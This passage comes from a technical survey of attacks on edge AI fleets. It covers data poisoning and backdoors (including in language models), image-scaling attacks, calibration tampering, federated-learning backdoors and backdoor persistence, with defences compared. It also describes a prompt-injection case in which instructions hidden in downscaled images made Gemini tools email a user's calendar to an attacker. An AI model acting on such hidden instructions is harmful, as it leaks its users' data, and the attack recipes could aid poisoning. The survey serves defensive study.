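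These findings are compatible with backdoors needing a fixed number of poisoned samples. In an attack on general quality, clean and poisoned samples train the model toward different outputs on the same inputs, so their proportions determine the outcome. Clean samples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor.

A fixed number of corrupted examples has not been shown to be enough for attacks on cameras and other sensors. Souly and colleagues tested only language models and a narrow set of simple backdoors. Their trigger was an exact string of text, whereas a physical trigger such as a sticker on a car looks different in every frame. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, and models that fit on a camera are much smaller than the ones they tested.

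Experiments on images mostly vary the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned samples rises with the share and their effects can't be separated. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, reports that attacks on a common type of image classifier generally fail when less than 1% of the data is poisoned, and some reach only 40% to 70% success at 1%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three backdoors in a model that answers questions about pictures failed completely at 0.1%.

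Such percentages are also hard to compare across datasets. One per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images, is 500 images, whereas the 0.01% of LAION-400M that cost $60 is 40,000. The digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes closest to a proper test on images because it kept the poisoned images fixed and added clean ones, but it used a very small network and an easy task. Someone would have to repeat it with a real detector and a physical trigger.

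### When one camera is enough

For a fleet, the amount of corrupted data an attacker needs also depends on which clips the maker keeps. Suppose 10,000 cameras upload 100 clips each, or a million in total. An attacker who needs 1% of them has to supply 10,000 clips and therefore control 100 cameras.

Few makers would pay people to label a million clips, most of which show an empty road or ordinary traffic. Suppose software keeps only the 2,000 clips that look like rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. One per cent of that set is 20 clips, and an attacker who owns one camera and knows how the software selects clips can supply all 20. If the maker chose 2,000 clips at random, that camera would contribute an average of one clip every five rounds, and the attacker would still need about 100 cameras to supply one per cent.

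The next table adds a case in which the maker accepts at most five clips from any camera. It also includes an attack that needs 250 clips whatever the size of the dataset. The figure of 250 comes from the language models and is only an illustration.

| What the attack requires | Maker uses all clips | Maker keeps 2,000 rare events | Maker keeps 2,000, at most five per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the clips | 100 cameras | 1 camera | 4 cameras |
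| 250 clips | 3 cameras | 3 cameras | 50 cameras |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of training data that is corrupted, selecting rare events makes the attack a hundred times easier. If it depends on the number of corrupted clips, the attack was already easy, however much ordinary footage there was. Limiting the number of clips taken from each camera helps in both cases, but helps most if the number of corrupted clips is what matters. The maker loses some useful footage this way, since a camera at a dangerous junction may legitimately record many rare events.

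The attacker in this example doesn't control the labels. If the 2,000 clips cover ten kinds of event equally, his 20 clips are 10% of one class. At that share, the two clean-label attacks succeeded on 48% and 2% of attempts. To reach 50% of the class, he would need 100 of its 200 clips, which is every clip his camera uploads.

### When field inputs become training data

When makers select rare events, they look for clips that the current model handles badly, so an image that fools a deployed camera is more likely to end up in the next model's training data. The image's effect on that model depends on how it is labeled.

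If a person labels the clip correctly, retraining may make the model resistant to the attack. Chathoth and Lee retrained a gait classifier on their altered signals with the right labels, and it classified 94% of such signals correctly. But when they trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, the generator's attacks succeeded 87% of the time.

If the maker saves money by letting the current model label new clips, an attack that fools this model also puts a wrong label in the next model's training data. The attacker doesn't have to bribe a labeller or break into a server. An attack that began with one device (*D* = 1 in the formula for expected harm) and lasted as long as the object was in view may then affect the whole fleet until somebody corrects the data and retrains the model.

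Automated pipelines can also turn one poisoned submission into several training examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a text filter whose training software generates about three synthetic examples from each submitted attack, so 18 poisoned submissions can account for about 1% of 6,000 training examples. Similarly, a camera maker that produces cropped, mirrored and darkened copies of each rare clip would also copy any poisoned clip among them.

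### Provenance records, filters and trusted tests

A provenance record states which device produced a clip, when, and who labelled it. The camera maker can also use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, to check that the stored clip is the one the camera sent. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing such hashes with web datasets, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the suggestion. The check also fails after harmless changes, such as resizing or re-encoding a picture, because they change its hash. The maker can avoid this by hashing the original clip and recording each later step separately.

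Provenance records can't show whether a scene was staged, because a staged clip from a genuine camera still has a valid signature and the right time and place. They are more useful after a suspected attack, when the maker can use them to find every clip that came from a suspect camera or labeller and retrain without those clips.

Filters search the training data for poisoned samples, and how well they work depends heavily on the attack. Activation clustering, for example, examines a network's internal response to each training sample and looks for a separate group within a class. According to a comparison in *RPP* (2026), it caught 97.8% of samples poisoned by the BadNets method and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean ones. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it caught 9.3% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 26.7% of clean samples.

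At those rates, if 20 of the 2,000 rare-event clips were poisoned with BadNets, the filter would find nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 55 clean clips. With Narcissus, it would find two of the 20 and flag about 530 clean clips, so discarding everything it flagged would remove about a quarter of the maker's rare events and leave most of the poisoned clips. Another filter in the same comparison, ASSET, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus samples but little more than half of those from two other attacks. A maker could run several filters, but this would produce more false alarms.

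Filters designed for whole-image labels may also fail on other tasks. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested their segmentation attacks against a defense that separates suspicious training samples by how quickly the model learns them, then retrains the model on the rest. The attacks still succeeded on 78% to 91% of targeted pixels.

A maker might vet a supplier's data by training a trial model on that batch alone and looking for odd behaviour. The findings of Clarke and colleagues also show that the batch could pass this test and still plant a backdoor once the maker mixes it with its own clean data, so the maker has to train the trial model on the mixture.

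The maker collects and labels a trusted test set separately, under close control. Such a set catches flipped labels well because they lower the model's score, but it seldom catches a backdoor because the maker doesn't know which trigger to include. The maker should report the score for each class, since an average over all traffic can hide a failure on ambulances. If the test clips come from the same uploads as the training data, the attacker's clips may end up in both, and the model will appear to handle them correctly.

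### The chance of access

Nobody has measured *p*, the chance of access. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, even though they had shown that it would be cheap. Raff and colleagues rate the probability as near zero. That is plausible for a company that films its own footage, has trusted staff label it and never retrains on data from the field, but much less plausible for one that selects rare events from thousands of devices it does not control.

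The difference can be large. Suppose that each of 10,000 camera owners has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to poison the maker's data, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tries is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

which is more than nine times the 1% assumed earlier for a backdoor that enters through the training pipeline. If the attack required 100 cameras, separate owners acting alone would practically never manage it, and only an organised group or someone who had hacked the fleet could.

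Such an owner has easy access but doesn't control the labels, which lowers the success rate *s*. With the clean-label rate of 48% instead of the 90% assumed earlier, the product of *p* and *s* is about five times its earlier value. With the clean-label rate of 2%, it is about a fifth of that value. A dishonest labeller would have the higher success rate, but there are far fewer labellers than cameras, and the maker knows their names.

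## Pre-processing: one function applied to every input

Someone who alters the code that prepares clips for the model can affect every clip, while a camera owner or a dishonest labeller can corrupt only the clips they handle. The pole-mounted camera's code decodes the compressed video, converts its colours, crops and resizes each frame, normalises (rescales) the pixel values and may remove noise. Devices with other sensors filter out unwanted frequencies, calibrate raw readings into physical units, and often extract features, such as the strongest frequencies in a second of vibration. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, treats this preparation as a separate layer of the system.

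Attacks on pre-processing are hard to divide into early and late. A model gives good answers only on inputs prepared as they were in training, so the maker runs much the same code on its training server and on every device. An attacker can exploit pre-processing by crafting one input, changing a file on one device, or altering the shared code, and the consequences differ greatly.

### Hiding one picture inside another

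Most image models accept a single input size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA that takes pictures of 200 by 66 pixels, while the cameras NVIDIA recommends for it produce pictures from 320 by 240 to 1,928 by 1,208. Software therefore has to shrink each picture before it reaches the model.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies pixels from a regular grid and ignores the rest. To reduce a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 256, it copies one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, which is 65,536 pixels out of 1,048,576, or 6.25%. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire small picture and can use the other 93.75% to show a person something else. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the principle on a 4-by-4 image and called the ignored pixels "camouflaging regions".

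Xiao and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic method. Given a source picture *S* that people should see and a target picture *T* that the model should receive, they look for the smallest change *Δ* that satisfies

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Under this condition, no pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from the target by more than *ε*. The method worked against the default resizing in three popular machine-learning frameworks. Xiao and colleagues also hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things and sent them to commercial image-recognition services. Baidu's, Aliyun's and Tencent's services classified every picture as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with over 0.9 confidence.

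The attacker has to know the model's input size and the resizing method, but nothing else about the model. Xiao and colleagues worked out both for the cloud services with at most 150 test images. Training a model to resist adversarial examples doesn't help, because the model receives an ordinary picture of a sheep.

The attacker must control individual pixels, which a driver in front of a street camera cannot do. The attack suits people who can submit or alter image files, such as a phone user or someone who has broken into a camera. It can also fail if the software crops or blurs a frame before resizing it, because the attacker's pixels may no longer lie on the grid or keep their values.

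### One trick for training and inference

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used the same method to hide a backdoor. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 pixels a side and trained a network that shrinks them to 32. The trigger, a black square in the corner, was hard to notice at full size but easy to see after shrinking. With 5% of the training pictures altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the trigger did not lower its success rate.

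An attacker can hide the trigger the same way in a picture submitted to the finished model. Alternatively, the attacker can hide it only in the training data and later put a real black square on a road sign, which requires no resizing trick.

As described in the previous section, an attacker who supplies clips usually doesn't control their labels. The method also makes this less of an obstacle. Quiring and Rieck blended a faint picture of a dog into pictures of cats so that the dog appeared only after shrinking. A labeller who looks at the full-size picture correctly writes "cat", and the network learns to associate the dog with that label. In principle, an attacker could make the shrunken picture show something else entirely, so that an honest label would be wrong. Labellers could catch this if the maker showed them the shrunken picture that the model will receive.

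### Why averaging blocks the attack

The remedy follows from how resizing works. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average over a window of the large one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, showed that the share *q* of pixels that can influence the result is at most

$$q\le\frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where *σ* is the width of the window and *β* the reduction ratio, each taken horizontally and vertically. If the window is narrower than the ratio, the software skips pixels. The window widths below come from the library versions that Quiring and colleagues examined in 2020.

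| Resizing method | Window width | Most pixels read, 1,024 to 256 | Most pixels read, 2,048 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear in OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Bilinear or bicubic in Pillow | Grows with the ratio | 100% | 100% |
| Area averaging | Equal to the ratio | 100% | 100% |

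These are upper limits. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour resizing when the ratio is an odd whole number. Reducing an image from 1,280 pixels to 256 would then read only 4% of its pixels, even with the bilinear method. An attacker who controls the image size can therefore choose a ratio with this weakness.

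Area averaging gives all the pixels in a block equal weight. Suppose a 4-by-4 block has a brightness of 200 and the attacker wants the small picture to show 100. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker changes one pixel. With averaging, blackening one pixel lowers the result only to 187.5, and reaching 100 requires blackening eight of the 16, which is easy to see. A correct anti-aliasing filter, which smooths away detail too fine for the small picture before sampling, has a similar effect.

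Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people would notice the hidden picture. Once the reduction ratio exceeded 5, most participants missed it in images made for OpenCV or TensorFlow, but they always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Two attacks designed to defeat area averaging still controlled the reduced image in every case, but they left the hidden picture visible in the full-size one. Averaging therefore protects a system only if someone looks at the full-size images, and nobody does that for most frames from a street camera.

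Another defence from the same study replaces each pixel that the resizing will read with the median of its neighbours. It blocked all the standard attacks and restored the correct classification in at least 99.6% of cases. Both defences take longer than nearest-neighbour resizing, so engineers may be tempted to leave them out on a slow chip. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) nevertheless concludes that these attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some platforms are vulnerable by default.

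### The revival in 2025

Five years later, the problem returned in products built on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and can follow instructions written in a picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures with hidden written instructions that appeared only after the pictures were shrunk. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. In the command-line tool, one such picture caused the model to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. This required the tool to be configured to approve the model's actions without asking the user.

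Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, to show users the image the model will receive, and to require confirmation for sensitive actions. The company suspects that phones and edge devices may be more vulnerable because they enforce fixed image sizes more often and their standard tools include weak resizing methods. It did not test this beyond the Assistant. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extended the idea to audio transformations.

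Later studies report widely different success rates. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, used the model's replies to refine hidden instructions, but they tested only one model on 20 images, and they give the success rate as 84.5% in the abstract and 87% to 91% in the results. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested 300 images on four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 pixels a side but did report it after the image was shrunk. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. When they gave the images to web-browsing agents, only about 4% of runs led to a harmful action.

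Area averaging did not stop this variant, and in a separate test it lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%. An image generator builds the text into the broad light and dark areas of a textured scene rather than a few sampled pixels, so even accurate shrinking reveals it. Zhao and colleagues did better by comparing what a model reads at several sizes and rejecting images where text appears only in the small versions. That cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% but required ten readings per image, which would hardly be practical on a battery-powered device.

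Averaging does not defend against ordinary adversarial examples either. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) found that blurring, compression, median filtering and resizing all failed to protect MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two models common on edge devices. These steps changed the models' outputs more on clean pictures than on attacked ones, and a defender can use that difference to detect the attack.

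### Calibration values and thresholds

An intruder on a device can leave the model alone and change the numbers around it. A simple calibration corrects a raw reading *x* with an offset *b* and a gain *g*:

$$x_{\text{cal}}=g\,(x-b)$$

Suppose a monitor on a factory motor raises an alarm when vibration exceeds 5 millimetres per second, with a gain of 1 and no offset. If an intruder lowers the gain to 0.7, a true reading of 7 becomes 4.9 and the alarm does not sound. In the street camera, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would discard every vehicle that scores in between. Small, distant and badly lit vehicles would disappear first, so the missed detections would look like the result of a dirty lens.

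Both changes affect one device, but a changed calibration can outlast the next model update. Calibration values correct an individual sensor, so a maker normally leaves them in place when it updates the fleet. Because they legitimately differ between devices, the maker would need a record of each device's factory values to check them. Thresholds are easier to check because a fleet usually shares them, but this also means that someone who changes the default threshold on the maker's server changes it on every camera.

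Some devices recalibrate themselves from recent readings. An attacker may then be able to shift the stored values by influencing what the sensor measures, without any access to the file. (Engineers also speak of calibration data in quantisation, which is a different process.)

### Altered code in apps and libraries

*Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the pre-processing code in Android apps. The researchers collected 517 apps with on-device models from Google Play, of which 320 used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made vision functions. ML Kit stores each picture with its width, height and rotation. Without needing to understand the model, the researchers inserted code that changed these values, then repackaged the app for distribution through a third-party store.

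Sang and colleagues inserted the code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56%. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, repeats this figure as the share of apps compromised, but inserting the code doesn't prove that it does harm. Sang and colleagues show the failure in two apps, where face detection and selfie segmentation stopped working. They say that most of the apps they tried failed, but not how many they tried. Huang and colleagues list this as the only study under manipulation of pre-processing. They class it as an attack through inputs, although Sang and colleagues rewrote part of the app.

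A repackaged app reaches only the people who install it, and reinstalling the genuine version removes the attack. An altered copy of ML Kit could have reached all 320 apps as their developers released new versions. Attackers plant malicious packages, as in the PyTorch case that Smith and Ingram describe, although that package stole data and did not alter model inputs.

However, an altered shared library does harm only if it behaves differently on the device than in training, or reacts to a trigger. If it swaps red and blue on both the training server and the cameras, the model learns from swapped colours and works about as well as before. A resizing function that blanks out any vehicle with a yellow sticker would act as a backdoor, and no inspection of the model file would find it because the weights are clean. An attacker could also replace area averaging with nearest-neighbour resizing,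 which would change few ordinary results but leave the whole fleet open to hidden pictures.

### When device and training code disagree

Makers often introduce pre-processing differences by accident, and the results indicate how much harm a deliberate change could do. *ML-EXray* (2021) measured the effects of common mistakes in image classifiers on edge devices. Rotating the input by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 21% to 39%, and normalising the input to the wrong range lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

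The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose training maps brightness values from 0–255 to the range −1 to 1, but the camera's code maps them to the range 0 to 1. Black then arrives as 0, which meant mid-grey in training, while white still arrives as 1. To the model, every picture has half its contrast and looks too bright, but the program reports no error.

Smaller differences come from the hardware and libraries. *SysNoise* (2023) notes that developers mostly train on RGB images, while many decoding chips output a more compact colour format. It also notes that changing only the decoder lowers accuracy. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that leaving out a centre crop changed accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues ran the same model on several phones, and 14% to 17% of nearly identical images were classified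 differently on at least one of them.

These differences help hide an attack, since a maker that already sees so much disagreement between devices may not notice a little more. They also make some attacks harder, because a hidden picture made for one resizing method may not appear under another. A maker can find many of the differences by sending fixed reference images through a device's whole pipeline and comparing the prepared pixels with those from the training server. This test would also reveal a changed gain or rotation, but not malicious code that runs only when triggered.

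### Reach, persistence and the three views

The place where someone makes a change matters more than which pre-processing step it affects.

| Step | Change to one input | Change to a file on one device | Change to shared code or defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Affects each device that receives the image and resizes it the same way; ends with the image, unless the maker trains on it | Weakens one device until someone restores the software | Weakens the whole fleet until a corrected release |
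| Calibration and thresholds | Usually no lasting effect, except on devices that recalibrate themselves | Affects one device; may survive model updates | Affects every device that takes the new defaults, until a corrected release |
| Normalising and feature code | No lasting effect | Affects one device until someone reinstalls the code | Affects the whole fleet, unless training used the same altered code |

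The formula for expected harm can give a much larger result for a changed default than for one altered camera. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass each camera daily and a raised threshold hides 5% of them. With the earlier 50% chance of access to one camera, and 30 days before anyone notices, the expected number of missed vehicles is 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 × 2,000 × 30 = 1,500. If the attacker has a 1% chance of changing the default for 10,000 cameras and the maker corrects it after two days, the number is 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 × 2,000 × 2 = 20,000. The maker would have to correct the default within about 3.6 hours to reduce that number to 1,500. Most of these misses would be useless to an attacker who wants to hide one particular car, so he might still prefer a single camera or a trigger.

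Pre-processing supports the view that attackers get in mainly through ordinary software, because changing a gain, a threshold or a rotation value takes access to a file and no machine-learning mathematics. It also supports the argument by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues that lasting harm depends on write access, since the same altered line of code affects one camera or the whole fleet depending on who distributes it. It gives less support to the view that puts the device first. An attacker who captures a camera can learn the input size and resizing method needed for a scaling attack, but still needs a way to feed image files to the other cameras. The classic form of the attack also becomes visible once the maker switches to area averaging.

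## Training: whether planted behaviour lasts

An altered resizing function stops doing harm once the maker replaces the file that contains it. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove because the same weights help the model detect ordinary cars. It may still disappear without anyone looking for it, since makers keep training deployed models on new data, which changes the weights. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, which largely determines how long an attack on training does harm.

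### Two goals in one loss function

Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, write the two conditions that a backdoored model has to meet as

$$f_{\theta}(x)=y,\qquad f_{\theta}(x\oplus\delta)=y^{*}$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an ordinary input with the correct answer *y*, *δ* for the trigger and *y\** for the attacker's answer. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, describe the training of such a model with the same kind of weighted average that Halder and colleagues used for general damage:

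$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

A share *α* of the training data is poisoned, and the trigger loss penalises any answer other than the attacker's on pictures that contain the trigger. Because the trigger distinguishes these pictures from ordinary ones, a network with enough spare capacity can bring both the trigger loss and the loss on ordinary pictures close to zero.

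The 2017 BadNets attack required no change to the training code, because ordinary training on the altered pictures minimised the losses on the normal task and the backdoor together. Some later attacks assume that the attacker has more access. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) describes attackers who rewrite the loss calculation, which lets them decide how heavily the trigger counts or which weights carry the backdoor.

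### Central, federated and continual training

Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, distinguish federated learning from central training, where devices upload their data to one server, and from distributed training, where devices exchange updates with one another without a central server. Continual learning concerns when training happens, so a maker can combine it with any of the three.

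| | Central training from scratch | Federated learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can plant a backdoor | Data suppliers, labellers, anyone with access to the training server | Also any device that sends updates | Also anyone who can alter the stored examples |
| When the attacker can act | Before each training run | Whenever the server selects his device | Before or during any update |
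| What happens to the backdoor later | It returns if the poisoned data is still in the archive | Honest updates may wear it away | It depends on how the updates protect old knowledge |

In central training, cleaning the archived footage matters more than replacing the model. A maker that retrains its detector from scratch every quarter discards the old backdoor along with the old weights, but the new model learns the same backdoor at full strength if the poisoned clips are still in the footage.

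### One camera among ten

Federated learning gives a device more direct influence over the shared model. In each round, the server sends the current model to a selection of devices and averages the changes they return. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the rule as

$$G_t=G_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\Delta_i$$

where *G* is the global model, *Δᵢ* is the change from device *i*, and *wᵢ* is that device's share of the round's data. If ten cameras hold equal amounts of data, each change should count for a tenth.

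The server cannot see how a camera arrived at its change, however. Suppose an attacker trains a backdoored model *X* and sends ten times the difference between *X* and the current model. The average then becomes

$$G_t=G_{t-1}+\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 10\,(X-G_{t-1})+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_i = X+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_i$$

The multiplication cancels the averaging, and the honest changes are small late in training, so the new global model is almost identical to *X*. The server then sends it to the fleet. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack. According to *SoK: Towards Security and Safety of Edge AI* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a single compromised participant can poison a model in one round, although some goals take several rounds or many devices.

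A server that checks the size of each update can blunt the attack. Norm clipping treats an update as one long list of numbers, sets a maximum length *τ* for it, and shrinks anything longer:

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 and the attacker's model *X* is 1.5 away from the current one. His multiplied update has length 15, the server cuts it to 1, and after averaging it moves the model by 0.1, about 7% of the way to *X*. He would need many rounds to reach *X*, and the honest cameras' updates would keep moving the model back.

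Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that excludes outliers. The trimmed mean sorts the changes sent for each weight and drops the highest and lowest before averaging. If nine cameras send changes of about 0.2 and the tenth sends 8, the plain average is about 0.98, but the trimmed mean stays near 0.2. Multi-Krum discards whole updates that lie far from the others. Both rules depend on an assumption about how many devices are malicious.

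Such checks are difficult to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects owners' privacy by showing the server only the combined update. Attack papers often assume that the server uses secure aggregation and so cannot spot a multiplied update, but Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not offer it. Even so, simple averaging is still the norm, and only three of the 14 industrial and academic platforms in their comparison list a robust aggregation rule.

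### How many devices an attacker can control

Earlier papers on attacks that lower a federated model's general accuracy commonly assumed that the attacker controlled between a fifth and half of all devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that a quarter of the installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would be 250 million devices. They argue that an attacker who breaks into devices and rewrites their updates could realistically control at most 0.01% of them, and that one who only feeds bad data to devices might manage 0.1%.

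With those shares and plain averaging, they measured the following accuracies.

| Dataset | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The measured accuracy losses with plain averaging are far smaller than earlier work had claimed, though ten points on FEMNIST is not negligible. The earlier claim was that one malicious device could make plain averaging fail completely. With norm clipping or robust aggregation, even attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device may contribute also worked well against bad data.

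This is more reassuring for the maker of a phone keyboard than for the maker of a street camera. In a fleet of 10,000 cameras, 0.01% is one camera, which an attacker can reach with a ladder. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already dealt with ordinary security flaws. If every camera has the same remotely exploitable flaw, an intruder may gain control of a large share of the fleet with little extra effort.

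Their figures do not cover backdoors, which do not change general accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in a simulation of 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of the 100 devices and did not scale up their updates. When all devices had similar data and reliable connections, several attacks succeeded almost every time. With uneven data, slow devices and dropped connections, the results varied widely.

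On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack kept working while three others had much lower success rates. Another attack did well on shopping records at one setting, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Adding malicious devices did not reliably help the attacker.

Random selection accounts for part of this. A device with a one in ten chance of joining each round has a one in 100,000 chance of joining five particular rounds in a row, and many earlier attacks assumed such steady access. Even the smallest share Chen and colleagues tested is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for rewritten updates, so backdoor attacks on a very large, well-secured fleet may be weaker still.

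In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report an attack that got past eight defences in tests on six datasets, even though the malicious devices did not communicate with one another and knew nothing about the server's defences. The attacker does not need to coordinate the devices but still has to take them over.

### What happens when the poisoning stops

Wingarz and colleagues state that a federated model can recover by itself once data poisoning stops, so malicious devices have to stay active at least through the later stages of training. They say the model also recovers from rewritten updates, but more slowly. Their paper is a review, and this summary of other people's work is mainly about poisoning in general, so it does not establish that every backdoor fades.

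Li and colleagues tested the idea directly on centrally trained image classifiers. They poisoned the data once, usually 10% of it, and then kept updating the model on clean images that gradually changed. They rotated the MNIST digits four degrees further at each update and shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 images. BadNets and two other backdoors faded over up to 15 updates, while accuracy on clean images stayed level.

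The loss function suggests why the planted behaviour fades. When the poisoned pictures are gone, *α* is zero, and training no longer rewards the model for responding to the trigger. Each update fits the weights to the new pictures, gradually erasing whatever is not needed to fit them. In earlier experiments, extra clean data did little against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but those poisoned examples stayed in the data throughout training.

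Li and colleagues define a backdoor's *survivability* as the number of updates for which its success rate stays above a chosen level (50% in their tests) after poisoning stops. Backdoors from the original training usually survived longer than those planted during an update. Backdoors also lasted longer when their triggers were more visible and when the data changed more slowly. Poisoning more pictures helped the attacker only up to a point, beyond which survivability fell to zero. Their theory, which covers simpler models than neural networks, does not predict this drop.

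A maker can make a model forget backdoors faster by adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Li and colleagues raised the rate to a high peak and lowered it again within each update, most backdoors did not survive a single update. Accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. Keeping the rate at the peak throughout also removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%.

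A backdoor that has partly faded can be harder to find than a fresh one. Neural Cleanse, an inspection tool, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any picture. When Li and colleagues relaxed the setting to catch backdoors that work only half the time, the average clean model also scored as suspicious.

### How an update can protect a backdoor

Training only on new data often makes a model lose what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A vehicle detector updated only on snowy scenes may do worse the following summer. Continual-learning methods are meant to prevent this, but Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that these methods can also preserve a backdoor along with the rest of what the model has learned.

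One such method is *replay*, which stores some old examples in a buffer and mixes them into each update. If ten of a maker's 1,000 stored clips are poisoned, the model will be trained on those ten at every update, possibly for years, although the attacker supplied them only once.

Other methods protect the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

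$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

*Fᵢ* estimates how much weight *i* mattered for the old data, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that helps to recognise cars has a large *Fᵢ* and can barely change, so the penalty also preserves a backdoor that depends on that weight. Some systems go further and add a separate module for each new task while freezing the older ones, so later training cannot weaken a backdoor inside a frozen module.

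*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured how a poisoned buffer affects a network attack detector. The test used one dataset, split into four stages, with a timing pattern as the trigger. With 1% to 10% of the buffer poisoned, the backdoor worked on 95% to 100% of the traffic that carried the pattern, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

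In a cruder attack, wrong labels on 1% of the buffer cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, nearly the same accuracy that Ariffin and colleagues measured for a model updated without any replay. Both attacks assume that someone can corrupt the stored examples, which are kept between updates. *Amnesia* (2026) points to another weak spot, the software that picks which stored examples to replay. An attacker who controls it can change which examples the model is retrained on without altering any of them.

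*BadGCL* (2026) derives a mathematical version of the argument for models that learn from graphs (data about linked items). If the attacker has tied the backdoor closely enough to the first task, the backdoor's loss cannot rise much unless the loss on that task rises too, so updates that preserve performance on that task also preserve the backdoor.

*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that contrastive learning makes this worse. This method trains a model to place similar inputs close together in its internal representation, so each replay reinforces both the poisoned examples' labels and their position in that representation.

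### Backdoors built to last

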